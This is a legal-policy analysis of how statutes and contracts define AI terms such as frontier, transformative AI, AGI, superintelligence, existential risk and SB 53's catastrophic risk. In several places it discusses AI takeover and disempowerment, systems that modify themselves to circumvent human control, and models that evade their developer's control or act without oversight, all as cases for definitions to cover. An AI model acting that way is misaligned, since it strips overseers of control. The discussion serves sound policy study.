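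Ball's draft distinguishes models from systems, much as Sun and colleagues do. A model is a "parameterized computational artifact" trained or adapted with data, and a system is one or more models together with code, tools, interfaces and other components. Developers train, fine-tune or release models, while deployers offer systems to other people. But the definition of frontier research refers first to training "models" and then to what "the system" should be able to do. A developer could train a model that falls short of human reasoning by itself, expecting tools and repeated attempts to make up the difference. Ball's wording would probably cover that developer because it is based on the aim for the whole system, whereas a test applied to the model alone could fail to cover them.

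## Transformative AI, general intelligence and superintelligence as statutory terms

"Transformative AI" is defined by its effect on society, while "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) and "superintelligence" are defined by how their abilities compare with people's. None of these terms depends on how a system compares with its competitors, so a rival's new release can't remove a model from the category, as it can with "frontier". But applying them requires someone to judge how far society has changed or whether a machine matches a human being, and both are much harder to check than the amount of computation in a training run.

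### Transformative AI and its three grades

The best-known definition of transformative AI comes from Holden Karnofsky, who wrote it in 2016 while running the grant-making organization Open Philanthropy. He defined it as potential future AI that brings about a transition "comparable to (or more significant than) the agricultural or industrial revolution". In *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019) prefer the term to "human-level AI" because AI could change society that much without having human-level abilities. For example, a set of separate programs that together did most scientific research would qualify, even if none of them could hold a conversation.

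They also collected three later definitions and found all four at least somewhat ambiguous. Allan Dafoe's covers AI that could lead to "radical changes in welfare, wealth or power", but leaves "radical" undefined. Michael Horowitz's covers AI that goes beyond a narrow task but falls short of superintelligence, so it would include an ordinary chatbot. The third, by Baobao Zhang and Dafoe, again uses the comparison with the industrial revolution.

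Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone base their own definitions on irreversibility. A change is "practically irreversible" if no group could undo it, even with the will, knowledge and resources to try. The adoption of electricity is an example, since removing it now would probably cause a catastrophic number of deaths. They use the breadth of such changes (how many parts of life they affect) and their extremity (how large they are for their time) to distinguish three grades of AI. Narrowly transformative AI could cause an irreversible change mainly in one field, as nuclear weapons did in warfare. Transformative AI could cause one that affects most important aspects of life, as electricity and the internal combustion engine did, and a widespread rise in productivity would be a sign of it. Radically transformative AI could also drastically change the measures of human progress and well-being, as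 the agricultural and industrial revolutions did.

Karnofsky's "transformative AI" is therefore roughly what Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone call *radically* transformative AI. They use plain "transformative AI" for the level below. If a statute left the term undefined and a court asked experts what it meant, the court would hear one definition that includes a technology like electricity and another that excludes it.

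### Why an effect makes a poor legal test

Many of the duties that legislators want to place on AI developers, such as safety testing, have to apply before release, when nobody can yet observe a model's effect on society. The industrial revolution took about a century in Britain, and broadly useful technologies often raise productivity only after people have improved them and developed complementary inventions. A statute that required a safety test for "AI that has transformed society" would therefore require it decades too late.

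Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone avoid this problem by grading AI on its *potential*, which means forecasting its effects early instead of measuring them late. They accept that nobody can be certain in advance how much change a type of system will bring. They suggest, as an example rather than a prediction, that scaled-up language models could plausibly have effects like those of earlier general-purpose technologies. If a statute adopted their middle grade, an expert who shared that view would say it covered every developer of a large language model, while a skeptic would say it covered none of them. A developer could not settle the matter by examining its own model.

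The effect also depends on how people use a system. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone note that AI surveillance could permanently strengthen authoritarian governments, but that this depends more on politics than on technology. The same face recognition model might change little in a country that bans police from using it, and a great deal in one that connects it to every street camera. The model would then count as transformative AI only in the second country.

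Causation would also be hard to prove. There is no clear evidence that any single technology brought about the agricultural or industrial revolution, and Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone attribute such changes to clusters of technologies interacting with society. If models from forty companies together transformed an economy, each company could argue that the change would have happened without its own model.

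In ordinary usage, "transformative" has an even weaker meaning. In 2018 Deloitte published a report on how AI was transforming finance, the Brookings Institution published one on how it was transforming the world, and the White House wrote that AI was "quickly transforming American life and American business". None of them meant a change on the scale of the industrial revolution. *Concepts in advanced AI governance* lists "transformative AI" among the terms that courts may interpret differently from experts, and a judge who relied on business reports could apply the term to a program that speeds up loan applications. American lawyers also know the word from copyright law, where a "transformative" use of someone else's work is more likely to count as fair use.

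A legislature could still use the word in a statement of purpose or to tell an agency which trends to watch. A loose meaning does little harm there because nobody's liability depends on it.

### The AGI clause between Microsoft and OpenAI

*Concepts in advanced AI governance* cites research showing that policymakers more often define AI by human-like performance, while AI researchers more often define it by technical function. However, the best-documented attempt to make legal rights depend on AGI is a contract between two companies.

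OpenAI's charter of April 2018 defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". When Microsoft invested in OpenAI in July 2019, OpenAI announced that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) describes the clause that followed, under which Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology if OpenAI achieved AGI. OpenAI's own board was originally to decide when that had happened (VentureBeat, *OpenAI's six member board will decide when we've attained AGI*), so Microsoft's rights depended on the judgment of the other party to the contract.

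The companies apparently added a financial test in 2023. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* relays a report by the news site The Information that the contract defined AGI as systems that can outperform humans at most commercially valuable work and that generate returns of about $100 billion or more for early investors. Willison quotes a slightly different account, in which the systems only need the *ability* to generate those profits. This difference could have decided a lawsuit, because an accountant can check whether investors have received $100 billion, but whether a system *could* earn that much is a matter of opinion.

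In either version, profit is a poor measure of intelligence. A mediocre chatbot with a billion subscribers might eventually earn $100 billion. A system that outdid every scientist would earn nothing until it left the laboratory. The test makes more sense as a commercial bargain, since it would have protected Microsoft's rights until the early investors could expect their full return.

In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft revised their agreement to require an independent expert panel to verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had reached AGI (OpenAI 2025). Verification would end the revenue share between the companies. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end on verification or in 2030, whichever came first. Its rights to models and products would continue through 2032 and include models developed after AGI. The announcement did not specify the panel's criteria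 or who would appoint its members.

The agreement set a different test for the period before any declaration of AGI. Microsoft could pursue AGI by itself, but if it used OpenAI's intellectual property to do so, the resulting models would be subject to compute thresholds much larger than the systems that companies were then using to train leading models. Neither party could know before training whether a model would turn out to be AGI, so they used compute as a proxy, as legislatures do.

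The AGI clause seems to have ended on April 27, 2026. OpenAI's *Next phase of Microsoft partnership* announced an amendment that day under which OpenAI's payments to Microsoft continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total cap. Willison and The Verge both concluded from those words that the clause had ended.

Two companies can renegotiate a test whenever it becomes awkward, as these two did repeatedly. A legislature can't do that as easily, and it would also have to deal with developers who had the opposite incentive. Declaring AGI would have freed OpenAI from obligations, so the danger was that it would declare too early. If a statute placed duties on anyone who built AGI, a developer would do best never to declare it. An expert panel that could only verify a developer's declaration would then have nothing to verify, so the statute would have to let a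 public authority investigate without waiting for a declaration.

### AGI in the defense act for 2026

Congress put the term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) into federal law in December 2025, in section 1535 of the defense authorization act, but the section does not define it. Under the text in AGORA, the policy of the Defense Department's new steering committee must cover systems that "approach or achieve artificial general intelligence". The committee must also study which technologies could lead to AGI and whether U.S. adversaries are pursuing it.

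Several of the committee's tasks concern "advanced or general purpose artificial intelligence". In ordinary usage, general-purpose AI means any system that handles many kinds of tasks, including every major chatbot. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold 2026), a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, summarizes these tasks as concerning "advanced AI and AGI", which treats general-purpose AI and AGI as equivalent. A court would probably presume that Congress meant different things by the two terms.

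The section does not assign anyone to decide whether AGI has arrived, and the committee would have to adopt a working definition. The Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff leads the committee together with the Deputy Secretary of Defense. Its choice of definition would not give or take away any company's rights, but it could determine how useful the committee is. If members take AGI to mean a machine that can do everything a person can, they may treat it as remote and cover it in a page. If they take it to mean software that does most office work, they will have to plan for changes in their own headquarters.

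An earlier bill, *S. 2604* (U.S. Congress, 2025), which Senator Mike Rounds introduced in July 2025, would have created an "Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee". The act instead created an "Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee" and made its subject "advanced artificial intelligence capabilities". This was probably an improvement, because the committee can work even if its members never agree on what AGI is. It must report to Congress by January 31, 2027, and otherwise only has to meet every three months. Basumallik and colleagues found no public sign by June 30, 2026 that the department had set up the committee, although the act doesn't require the department to announce it.

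### Superintelligence in the Hawley-Blumenthal bill

The Hawley-Blumenthal bill, which Congress has not enacted, does define "artificial superintelligence". The U.S. Senate text requires three characteristics, and an AI qualifies if it has all of them or if someone could easily modify it to have them:

- It can operate autonomously and effectively for long periods, in open-ended environments and in pursuit of broad objectives.
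- It can "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains or tasks".
- It can potentially modify or enhance its own functions in ways that could plausibly circumvent human control, posing "substantial and unprecedented risks to humanity".

Experts usually reserve "superintelligence" for a system far better than the best people in nearly every field. The bill's second characteristic is much easier to satisfy. A system only has to match people in most domains, and the bill doesn't specify whether the comparison is with an average person or a leading specialist. OpenAI's charter requires AGI to outperform humans, so a system that only equaled people at most mental work could be superintelligence under the bill without being AGI under the charter. A developer might use the reasoning in *Bond* to argue that the term "superintelligence" should narrow the definition,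 since few people would use it for a machine that only matched them.

The third characteristic narrows the definition again by excluding a system that far surpassed every human but could not change itself, unless a developer could easily add that ability. It also includes a conclusion about danger, so a developer could argue that its system was not superintelligent because humans controlled it securely. But the wording includes both "potentially" and "could plausibly", so an official who wanted to find the characteristic present would need little evidence.

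These weaknesses matter less than they would in a prohibition, because developers' duties under the bill depend on its compute threshold, not this definition. The Department of Energy would use its tests to help Congress judge whether systems could reach superintelligence. If superintelligence seemed likely to arise, the department would propose ways to prevent or manage it, including potential nationalization. The bill gives no official the power to declare that superintelligence exists. Congress would have to judge the evidence itself and pass another act to respond.

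### Draft treaties on superintelligence

A treaty prohibiting superintelligence would need a firmer test, because it would have to stop a project before a superintelligent system existed. If the treaty banned only "the creation of superintelligence", each government could insist until the final training run that its project would not produce one, and the other parties could not prove otherwise without building or testing the system.

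The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in California, published a draft international agreement in November 2025 that addresses this problem by limiting training compute. Countries would verify the limits by tracking AI chips and how their owners use them. Inspectors would have to measure how much computation a country had used, which is difficult but possible, and no one would have to rule on whether a system was superintelligent. But the draft would also stop research that advances toward superintelligence, so someone would still have to decide which research does. A paper on training models more efficiently might be an ordinary engineering result or a large step toward superintelligence, depending on what others later built with it.

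### Five words applied to three systems

Suppose a legislature has passed an AI law without defining its main term, and a court has to apply that law to three systems.

The first is a small protein-design model that a university group trained with 10^21 operations. It designs proteins, including toxic ones, better than any earlier tool, and does nothing else. Only the group has used it so far.

The second is an AI company's unreleased research model, trained with more than 10^26 operations. It is stronger than any model on the market and does most of the company's computer-based research, working unaided for days at a time. A few hundred employees have access to it.

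The third is an ordinary chatbot. It is two years old, and its developer has replaced it with stronger models. Insurance companies use it to process claims and have dismissed half of their claims staff.

The table uses a narrow reading, a broad reading and the reading experts intend. The readings of "advanced" and "frontier" follow from the origins and uses of those words described earlier.

| Word | Reading | Protein model | Research model | Chatbot |
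|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced | Narrow: among the strongest general-purpose systems | No | Yes | No |
| | Broad: does more than older software | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| | Experts: (a) far more capable and dangerous than existing systems, or (b) highly capable and general-purpose | (a) only | Both | (b) only |
| Frontier | Narrow: one of the two strongest models | No | Yes | No |
| | Broad: at the leading edge of any field | Yes | Yes | No |
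| | Experts: highly capable foundation model that could be dangerous | No | Yes | Probably not |
| Transformative | Narrow: has already changed society as the industrial revolution did | No | No | No |
| | Broad: has changed how an industry works | No | No | Yes |
| | Experts: could change society as the industrial revolution did | No | Possibly | No |
| General intelligence | Narrow: does everything a person can do | No | No | No |
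| | Broad: handles many kinds of tasks | No | Yes | Yes |
| | Experts: outperforms people at most economically valuable work | No | Disputed | No |
| Superintelligence | Narrow: surpasses all of humanity combined | No | No | No |
| | Broad: surpasses people at some difficult mental task | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| | Experts: far surpasses the best people in nearly every field | No | Probably not | No |

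Most experts would want a law on powerful AI to cover the research model. "Advanced" and "frontier" cover it on every reading. "Transformative" in its everyday sense does not, because the model has not yet changed anything outside its own company. It covers the aging chatbot instead. A legislature that chose the word with Karnofsky's definition in mind could therefore end up regulating the insurers' software but not the laboratory.

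Whether the research model is a general intelligence depends on whether one measures "most economically valuable work" by occupations, hours or wages. The charter's definition also doesn't settle whether physical work counts. If it does, a model without a robot body might never qualify, however good its research. The model may more easily meet the Hawley-Blumenthal definition of superintelligence. If it matches people at most mental tasks and could rewrite its own training code in ways that evade supervision, it might have all three characteristics, even though most experts wouldn't call it superintelligent.

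Most of the experts' readings exclude the protein model, although it can design toxins. Among those readings, it qualifies only under the definition of "advanced" that ignores generality or, if it could permanently change biological warfare, under Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's lowest grade. The broad reading of "superintelligence" would include it because no human designs proteins as well. But that reading would also include a pocket calculator, so a court would surely look for a narrower one.

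The chatbot has had the largest visible effect of the three, but experts wouldn't call it transformative in Karnofsky's sense. It might not even be narrowly transformative, since the insurers could presumably hire people again. Garcia and Tursman offer a better way to handle such a case in their Aspen Digital handbook on legal definitions of AI. They point out that labor displacement is much older than modern AI, and that a law can sometimes address a harm directly without defining AI. An employment law on mass dismissals would apply to the insurers whichever of the five words described their software.

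## Existential risk: the philosophers' definition and the one in US law

A law on powerful AI can define a harm as well as a class of systems. Since December 2022, one part of federal law has defined "existential risk" as the potential for human extinction. The philosophers who brought the term into use also include disasters that people survive but never recover from. The difference matters for AI because some of the outcomes that worry researchers most, such as a permanent loss of human control, could leave everyone alive.

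### The philosophers' definitions from 2002 to 2020

The philosopher Nick Bostrom prompted much of the academic research on existential risk with a 2002 paper that sorted risks by how many people they affect and how severely. *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024), a report from the research organization RAND, repeats two of his examples of risks that are not existential. The thinning of the ozone layer affects everyone but can be endured, and a genocide is terminal for its victims but confined to one people. An existential risk is both global and terminal, and would either annihilate the intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Bostrom's examples of curtailed potential included a misguided world government and a badly programmed superintelligence, so the concept included AI from the start.

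In 2013 Bostrom changed the wording to the "premature extinction" of such life, or the permanent and drastic destruction of its "potential for desirable future development". Greaves (2023) explains in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* why the definition needs the word "premature". Humanity will die out eventually, if only because the universe will run down, and nobody can treat that as a catastrophe to prevent. The word "desirable" means that someone has to judge which futures are good.

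*Existential risk and existential hope* (Cotton-Barratt and Ord, 2015) proposes defining an existential catastrophe as an event that destroys a large fraction of the future's expected value, which is the average value of all possible futures, weighted by their probability. Suppose the future is worth 100 units if civilization carries on and nothing if humanity dies out tomorrow. Then a dictatorship takes over the world. The future is worth 5 if the dictatorship lasts, but there is a 1% chance that someone will overthrow it and restore the value to 100. The expected value has fallen to about 6, so the takeover was an existential catastrophe on this definition, even though the best future still open to humanity is worth 100 and, in that sense, humanity has lost no potential.

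Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020) again defined existential risks in terms of potential, as those that threaten "the destruction of humanity's long-term potential". Ord includes extinction, a collapse from which survivors can never rebuild civilization, and a dystopia that nobody can escape, such as a totalitarian regime that rules the entire world. He uses "humanity" to mean roughly what Bostrom meant by intelligent life from Earth, so it would include descendants who no longer belonged to our species.

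### Before the event or after it, and on whose evidence

Greaves, a philosopher at Oxford, sets out the choices that these definitions leave open. One is whether to judge a catastrophe by what actually follows from it or by what one could expect at the time. If an existential catastrophe is an event that destroys most of the future's value, nobody living through it can be certain that it is one. A dictatorship that looked permanent might fall after ten years, which would mean it had never been an existential catastrophe.

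Judging by results also has odd implications. If someone helped a stranger cross the road, and a long chain of accidents led to a permanent world tyranny a century later, the helpful act would count as an existential catastrophe. Greaves finds this a little strange but not absurd, since nobody could have foreseen the result and calling the act a catastrophe would not mean that anyone had to stop helping strangers. She still prefers to define the term by expected value before the event.

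A definition based on expected value requires probabilities, and Greaves considers three kinds. The first is the evaluator's own degrees of belief, however unreasonable. The second is objective chance, which President Kennedy seemed to have in mind when he put the chance of nuclear war in the Cuban Missile Crisis at between one in three and even. The third, which Greaves leans toward, is evidential probability, meaning the degree of confidence that the available evidence supports. Evidence differs between people and changes over time, so on this view an event can be an existential catastrophe relative to one person's evidence but not another's.

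One of her examples tests how such a definition should work. A dictatorship takes over the world with the help of powerful AI, which makes its rule permanent, but only the inner circle knows this. Everyone else goes on hoping to overthrow it. Years later the public learns the truth. On the day of the discovery, the future looks far worse than it did the day before, yet the discovery did no damage, and most people would say that the catastrophe was the takeover. Greaves therefore counts only the changes in probability that an event would *cause*, and ignores what it merely reveals. In symbols, an event C is an existential catastrophe if

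E[V, p] − E[V, p_C] > α × (E[V, p] − E[V, p_X])

V is the value of the future, and p is the set of probabilities before the event C. p_C is p adjusted for what C would cause, and p_X is the set of probabilities if humanity went extinct immediately and painlessly. The left side is the expected value that C destroys, and the right side is a fraction, α, of what immediate extinction would destroy. Greaves suggests 90% for α but thinks 50% would also be reasonable.

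The dictatorship with a 1% chance of overthrow destroys 94 of the 100 units of expected value, so it is an existential catastrophe whether α is 50% or 90%. If the chance of overthrow were 20%, the expected value would be 24 and the loss 76, so the takeover would qualify at 50% but not at 90%. The choice of α, which a philosopher can leave open, could decide the outcome of a lawsuit.

Greaves concludes that definitions based on potential, once made precise, amount to definitions based on expected value. She adds the condition that the loss must be permanent. Without it, the definition would include a case in which a sadist creates an astronomical number of people, tortures them all, and dies, after which life returns to normal. She excludes this case because it is unrealistic, not because it would be less bad. She calls this "going descriptive", which means replacing some of the value language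 with factual language that picks out the cases people actually worry about. This usually narrows a definition, and one that mentions only extinction goes about as far in this direction as possible.

### Contested values and the case for extinction alone

Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, object to defining existential risk by lost value. They argue that the field's dominant approach relies on three sets of ethical assumptions: utilitarian (the best outcome is the one with the most total well-being), transhumanist (people should use technology to go beyond present human limits) and longtermist (the very distant future matters enormously today). Most people do not hold this combination of views, so Cremer and Kemp find it undemocratic for the field to speak for humanity, particularly since they see its approach as aligned with the interests of elites who are adding to the risk.

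Greaves could reply that her formula doesn't require any of the three, because readers can supply their own theory of value for V. This answers part of the objection in philosophy, but not in law, where someone would have to choose V for everybody. If humanity stayed on Earth at its present size for another million years and then died out, many people would call that a splendid future, but someone who hoped for trillions of happy people spread across the galaxy would call it the loss of nearly everything. A statute that defined existential risk by lost value would leave an official or a judge to choose between these views. Willis and colleagues quote the political scientist Joseph Nye's related complaint that utilitarian reasoning sets up a "dictatorship of future generations over the present one".

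The term "extinction" avoids most of this problem, since people can agree on whether humanity has died out without agreeing on what makes a future good, or even that extinction would be bad. Greaves mentions writers who think human extinction might be better for other animals, and they would still use the word the same way as everyone else. She also notes that every existing definition of existential catastrophe uses value terms, except those that mention only extinction.

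A forum post, *Longtermist (especially x-risk) terminology has biasing assumptions*, argues that the narrower word excludes less than it seems to. A collapse that left humanity unable ever to leave Earth would be a form of premature extinction, because humanity would die out much sooner than if it had spread through space. This is a reasonable point about the very long run, but it would be of little use to an official, who would have to classify a disaster by its effects many millions of years later. It also doesn't cover a tyranny that lasts for the rest of humanity's existence without shortening it.

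The meaning of extinction is also unclear in some cases. Willis and colleagues cite research that treats humanity as extinct once fewer than 5,000 people remain. They also describe disagreement over whether humanity would continue if people uploaded their minds to computers or lost their free will to a powerful manipulator. A legislature could settle the first point by setting a minimum population. The other questions may never come up, though a developer of digital minds would have an interest in how legislators answered them.

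### The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, clause by clause

The act became law on December 23, 2022, as part of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2023. Under its definitions, now in 6 U.S.C. § 821, an existential risk is "the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction".

Bostrom's definition uses "potential" to mean the good future that humanity might lose, while the act uses it to mean the possibility that something terrible will happen. The act sets no minimum probability, so read literally, it covers even a one-in-a-billion chance. It also doesn't require the extinction to be premature, although a separate provision limits the main estimates to the next 30 years, which excludes extinction at the end of the universe.

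The outcome only has to "result in" extinction, so it can cause extinction indirectly. A war would qualify if it destroyed farming and the survivors starved over two generations, but not if the survivors lived on indefinitely as subsistence farmers, however hopeless their prospects.

The act is broader than the philosophers' definitions in one respect. Greaves thinks the replacement of humans by another kind of being need not be a catastrophe, provided that the new beings were just as intelligent and capable of well-being. Under the act, the risk of that replacement would probably be an existential risk, because humans would be extinct. Most legislators would presumably want the act to cover it.

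The second term, "global catastrophic risk", covers much of what the first leaves out. It means the risk of events "consequential enough to significantly harm or set back human civilization" at the global scale. The harm need not be permanent, so the term includes both an unrecoverable collapse and one that people repair within a century. The act has no separate term to distinguish the two, although that distinction is central to Bostrom's and Ord's concept of existential risk.

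It is less clear whether the act's definition covers tyranny and disempowerment. A world dictatorship might keep the power stations running and the universities open. Whether it had "significantly harmed" civilization would depend on whether "civilization" covers freedom as well as technology and institutions, and the act defines neither "civilization" nor "significantly". The same doubt applies if AI systems permanently took over every important decision while people lived in comfort. It would be easier to call this a harm to civilization if people had resisted, but even then the act's wording doesn't make clear whether it would count.

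The third term, "global catastrophic and existential threats", is much broader than its name suggests. It includes threats that may cause either "systemic failure or destruction of critical infrastructure" or significant harm to human civilization, so infrastructure failure alone is enough. The act uses an earlier statute's definition of critical infrastructure, which covers systems vital to the United States. A cyberattack that disabled the American power grid for a year could therefore be a "global catastrophic and existential threat" even if it affected no other country.

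The definition also doesn't mention extinction. An earlier Senate bill, the *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022*, included threats that could "lead to human extinction" and required harm to civilization to be "at the global scale". The definition Congress enacted contains neither phrase. Omitting extinction probably changes little, since anything that could kill everyone would also do significant harm to civilization.

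The act gives examples of these threats: severe pandemics, nuclear war, asteroid and comet impacts, supervolcanoes, sudden and severe climate change, and intentional or accidental threats from "the use and development of emerging technologies". It doesn't name AI, which falls only under the last example.

The table applies the definitions to the risk of seven outcomes. The entries for the act are interpretations of its text, because no court has ruled on these cases.

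| Outcome | Existential risk for Ord and Greaves | "Existential risk" in the act | "Global catastrophic risk" in the act | "Global catastrophic and existential threats" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone dies | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Flourishing successors replace humans | Not necessarily | Probably | Arguably | Arguably |
| Civilization collapses for good, but people survive | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
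| Civilization collapses and recovers in a century | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| A tyranny rules the world permanently | Yes | No | Probably | Probably |
| AI takes permanent control and people live in comfort | Depends on the value lost | No | Disputed | Disputed |
| The US power grid fails for a year | No | No | Probably not | Yes |

These definitions have a limited legal role. Section 823 of the U.S. Code requires the Secretary of Homeland Security to report to Congress on global catastrophic and existential risk within a year of the act and every ten years after that. Each report must include expert estimates of the total risk over the next 30 years, a list of possible threats that includes very unlikely ones, and a forecast of whether the risk will rise or fall over the next ten years. The Secretary must also recommend legislation where appropriate.

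The planning duties depend on a fourth and much milder term, "catastrophic incident", which means a disaster that causes extraordinary casualties or damage, mass evacuations, or severe disruption "in an area". A very large hurricane would probably qualify. Federal agencies must plan how to supply food, water, shelter and other basic needs after such an incident, and the Federal Emergency Management Agency must then test the strategy in an exercise. Using a milder term for these duties makes sense because relief plans are useful only if people survive.

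None of these duties falls on an AI developer. The act doesn't require a company to test a model, report an incident or answer the Secretary's questions, and section 825 gives the Secretary no new authority except to coordinate the assessments and reports. A loose definition therefore does little harm, because officials who read "global catastrophic risk" too broadly would just write a longer report.

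### How RAND read the act and applied it to AI

Homeland Security asked a research center run by RAND to carry out the assessment. Willis and colleagues published it in 2024 and covered six threats, including AI. They interpreted "emerging technologies" to mean AI and synthetic biology, and discussed synthetic biology in their chapter on pandemics.

The act confines "existential risk" to extinction, but they interpreted that term and related ones broadly, as involving more than the number of deaths. Their framework has four kinds of consequence: deaths, damage to ecosystems, breakdown of economies and governments, and "reduced human capability", which includes the loss of health, social ties and control over one's environment. They centered the analysis on the collapse of civilization, both as a catastrophe in itself and as a possible route to extinction. They included slow harms as well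 as sudden ones, and used a definition based on deaths and dollars of damage only alongside these other measures.

A court would have less freedom to widen "existential risk" in this way, because the enacted definition clearly specifies extinction. This limit hardly matters for an advisory report, since officials can study most of the same outcomes under "global catastrophic risk".

The act asks for estimates of likelihood, but Willis and colleagues did not make probabilities their main result, and some of the six assessments give none. They explain that the evidence for several of the threats is too thin to support a reliable number, and that the threats arise in such different ways that ranking them by probability would be more misleading than informative. They were highly confident that extinction is permanent, but had low confidence in anyone's understanding of how a catastrophe turns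 into a collapse or whether people would recover.

RAND compares AI to gas poured on a fire because it mostly makes other dangers worse, whereas an asteroid or a virus does harm directly. AI can do this when malicious people use it or when it influences important systems in ways that conflict with human goals. For example, a leader might order a nuclear strike because a faulty AI system falsely detected incoming enemy missiles. Most of the risk that RAND attributes to AI therefore comes through other items on the act's list, such as nuclear war and pandemics.

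RAND's summary of the worst consequences mentions human extinction for large asteroids and nuclear war. For AI it mentions "human disempowerment", which the act's definition of existential risk does not include. Willis and colleagues found "no compelling evidence" that an AI takeover could occur in the next 30 years, and thought its likelihood over a century could not be known. They also found it unclear how losing control of a very capable AI system would lead to a catastrophe.

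Whether a loss of control is itself a catastrophe depends on the definition. Willis and colleagues treat it as a possible cause of catastrophe and ask what harm would follow. For Bostrom or Ord, a permanent loss of control could be the catastrophe itself, because humanity could no longer decide its own future. RAND's own framework supports this view, since it counts lost control over one's environment as a reduction in human capability. The assessment would have been stronger if it had applied that category to its takeover scenario.

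Willis and colleagues also report a 2022 survey of 559 AI researchers, in which the median respondent gave a 5% probability that the long-run effect of advanced AI would be "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)". The median was also 5% in a 2016 survey with the same questions, and 2% in a similar survey in 2019. These numbers don't measure existential risk as the act defines it, because the question mentioned extinction only as an example. A respondent who feared permanent tyranny could have given the same answer as one who expected everyone to die.

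The choice of word can affect how large the danger seems. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, a RAND scientist describes pandemics and nuclear war as more real and tangible concerns than AI doom. Killing everyone is very difficult, even for a capable adversary, so someone who asks only about extinction has good reason to expect a low estimate of the risk. The estimate might be quite different for a permanent loss of control, which may not require killing anybody. An assessor who considers only the act's "existential risk" could correctly report that AI poses little of it, while leaving out much of what worried the researchers.

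### Existential risk in a courtroom

Courts usually deal with harm after it has happened, but they couldn't do that with an existential catastrophe. Extinction would leave no judges, and a permanent tyranny would probably leave judges but none free to rule against it. After a collapse, the survivors could perhaps hold a trial, but the philosophers' definitions would require them to decide whether civilization would recover in five hundred years, which they couldn't know. A definition that depends on an event's actual results is therefore useless in court, whatever its merits in philosophy.

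Courts sometimes act when no harm has occurred. They can stop a company from building an unsafe dam or convict a driver of endangering people the car missed. In a negligence case, they ask what a reasonable person would have foreseen with the information available at the time. This test resembles Greaves's evidential probabilities and suggests whose evidence counts. A court could ask what a reasonable developer would have known on the day it released the model.

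But a judge who rules on a dam can hear evidence about many other dams, including some that failed, while nobody can offer comparable evidence about human extinction. Willis and colleagues found little data on AI risk and little rigorous modeling to make up for the missing data.

Suppose a legislature made it a crime to release an AI model that "poses an existential risk", and copied the act's definition. The prosecution could call one of the researchers who put the probability of an extremely bad outcome at 5%, and the defense could call an expert who saw no compelling evidence of any such danger within 30 years. If the jury took "potential" literally, even a remote possibility would be enough, so the law might prohibit nearly every capable model. But if the jury required proof that the particular model could cause extinction, the law might never apply. A defendant would also have a strong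 argument that the law was too vague to give fair notice of what it prohibited.

A minimum probability, such as one in ten thousand, would make the wording more precise, but the probability would be no easier to establish. A definition based on expected value would be even harder to apply, because a court would need a probability for every kind of future, a judgment of how good each one would be, and a figure for α.

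A legislature could give the judgment to an expert agency instead. A court reviewing the agency's decision would mainly ask whether the agency had legal authority to make it and had considered the evidence reasonably, so the court would not have to estimate the chance of extinction itself. The agency would face the same lack of evidence, but it could revise its view as evidence accumulated, which a jury can't do after a verdict. Legislatures that want courts to enforce a duty directly have mostly chosen a smaller, measurable harm, such as a stated number of deaths or amount of damage.

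## Catastrophic and systemic risk: deaths, damage and listed causes

Laws that fine AI developers must define a harm that companies can plan for and courts can recognize. American state laws call this harm "catastrophic risk", measure it in casualties or dollars, and tie it to a short list of causes. The European Union uses the term "systemic risk", which it defines without casualty or dollar figures. Neither term requires a threat to human survival, and in California a danger to 51 people can qualify as catastrophic risk.

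Most of the duties in California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, concern catastrophic risk. Large developers must publish a framework for managing that risk and follow it, summarize their risk assessments when they release a model, and send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risk from models they use internally. No frontier developer may make a materially false statement about catastrophic risk. Developers must also report any "critical safety incident", which the act defines separately, within 15 days of discovering it. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation from large developers.

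### California's definition, phrase by phrase

Under the enacted text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work with a frontier model will "materially contribute" to one of two harms. One is the death or serious injury of more than 50 people. The other is more than $1 billion in damage to property or loss of property. The harm must also arise from a single incident in which the model does one of these things:

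- It gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- It acts with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision", and its conduct is a cyberattack or would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had done it.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

The definition therefore requires both a large enough harm and a listed cause. Under the enacted text, an escape from a developer's control counts only if it could lead to the deaths, injuries or damage. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, a guide to the act, instead lists the casualty and damage figures and the causes together, joined by "or", which would make any escape a catastrophic risk, however harmless.

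"Foreseeable" brings in the reasonable-person test from negligence law. "Material" is harder to interpret, because it could mean likely enough or important enough to take seriously. Suppose a developer estimates a one-in-5,000 chance that someone will use its model to start a pandemic that kills ten million people. The developer could leave this risk out of its framework if "material" means likely, but must include it if "material" means important, since the expected toll is 2,000 deaths. The act directs courts to construe it liberally to achieve its purposes, which favors the second reading.

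A model can "materially contribute" without being the only or main cause. If a terrorist group already had the equipment and most of the knowledge to make a nerve agent, a model that solved the group's last technical problem would probably have contributed materially. The definition covers risks from developing, storing, using and releasing a model, so a developer must consider what could happen if someone stole the model from its servers or if the model misbehaved during testing.

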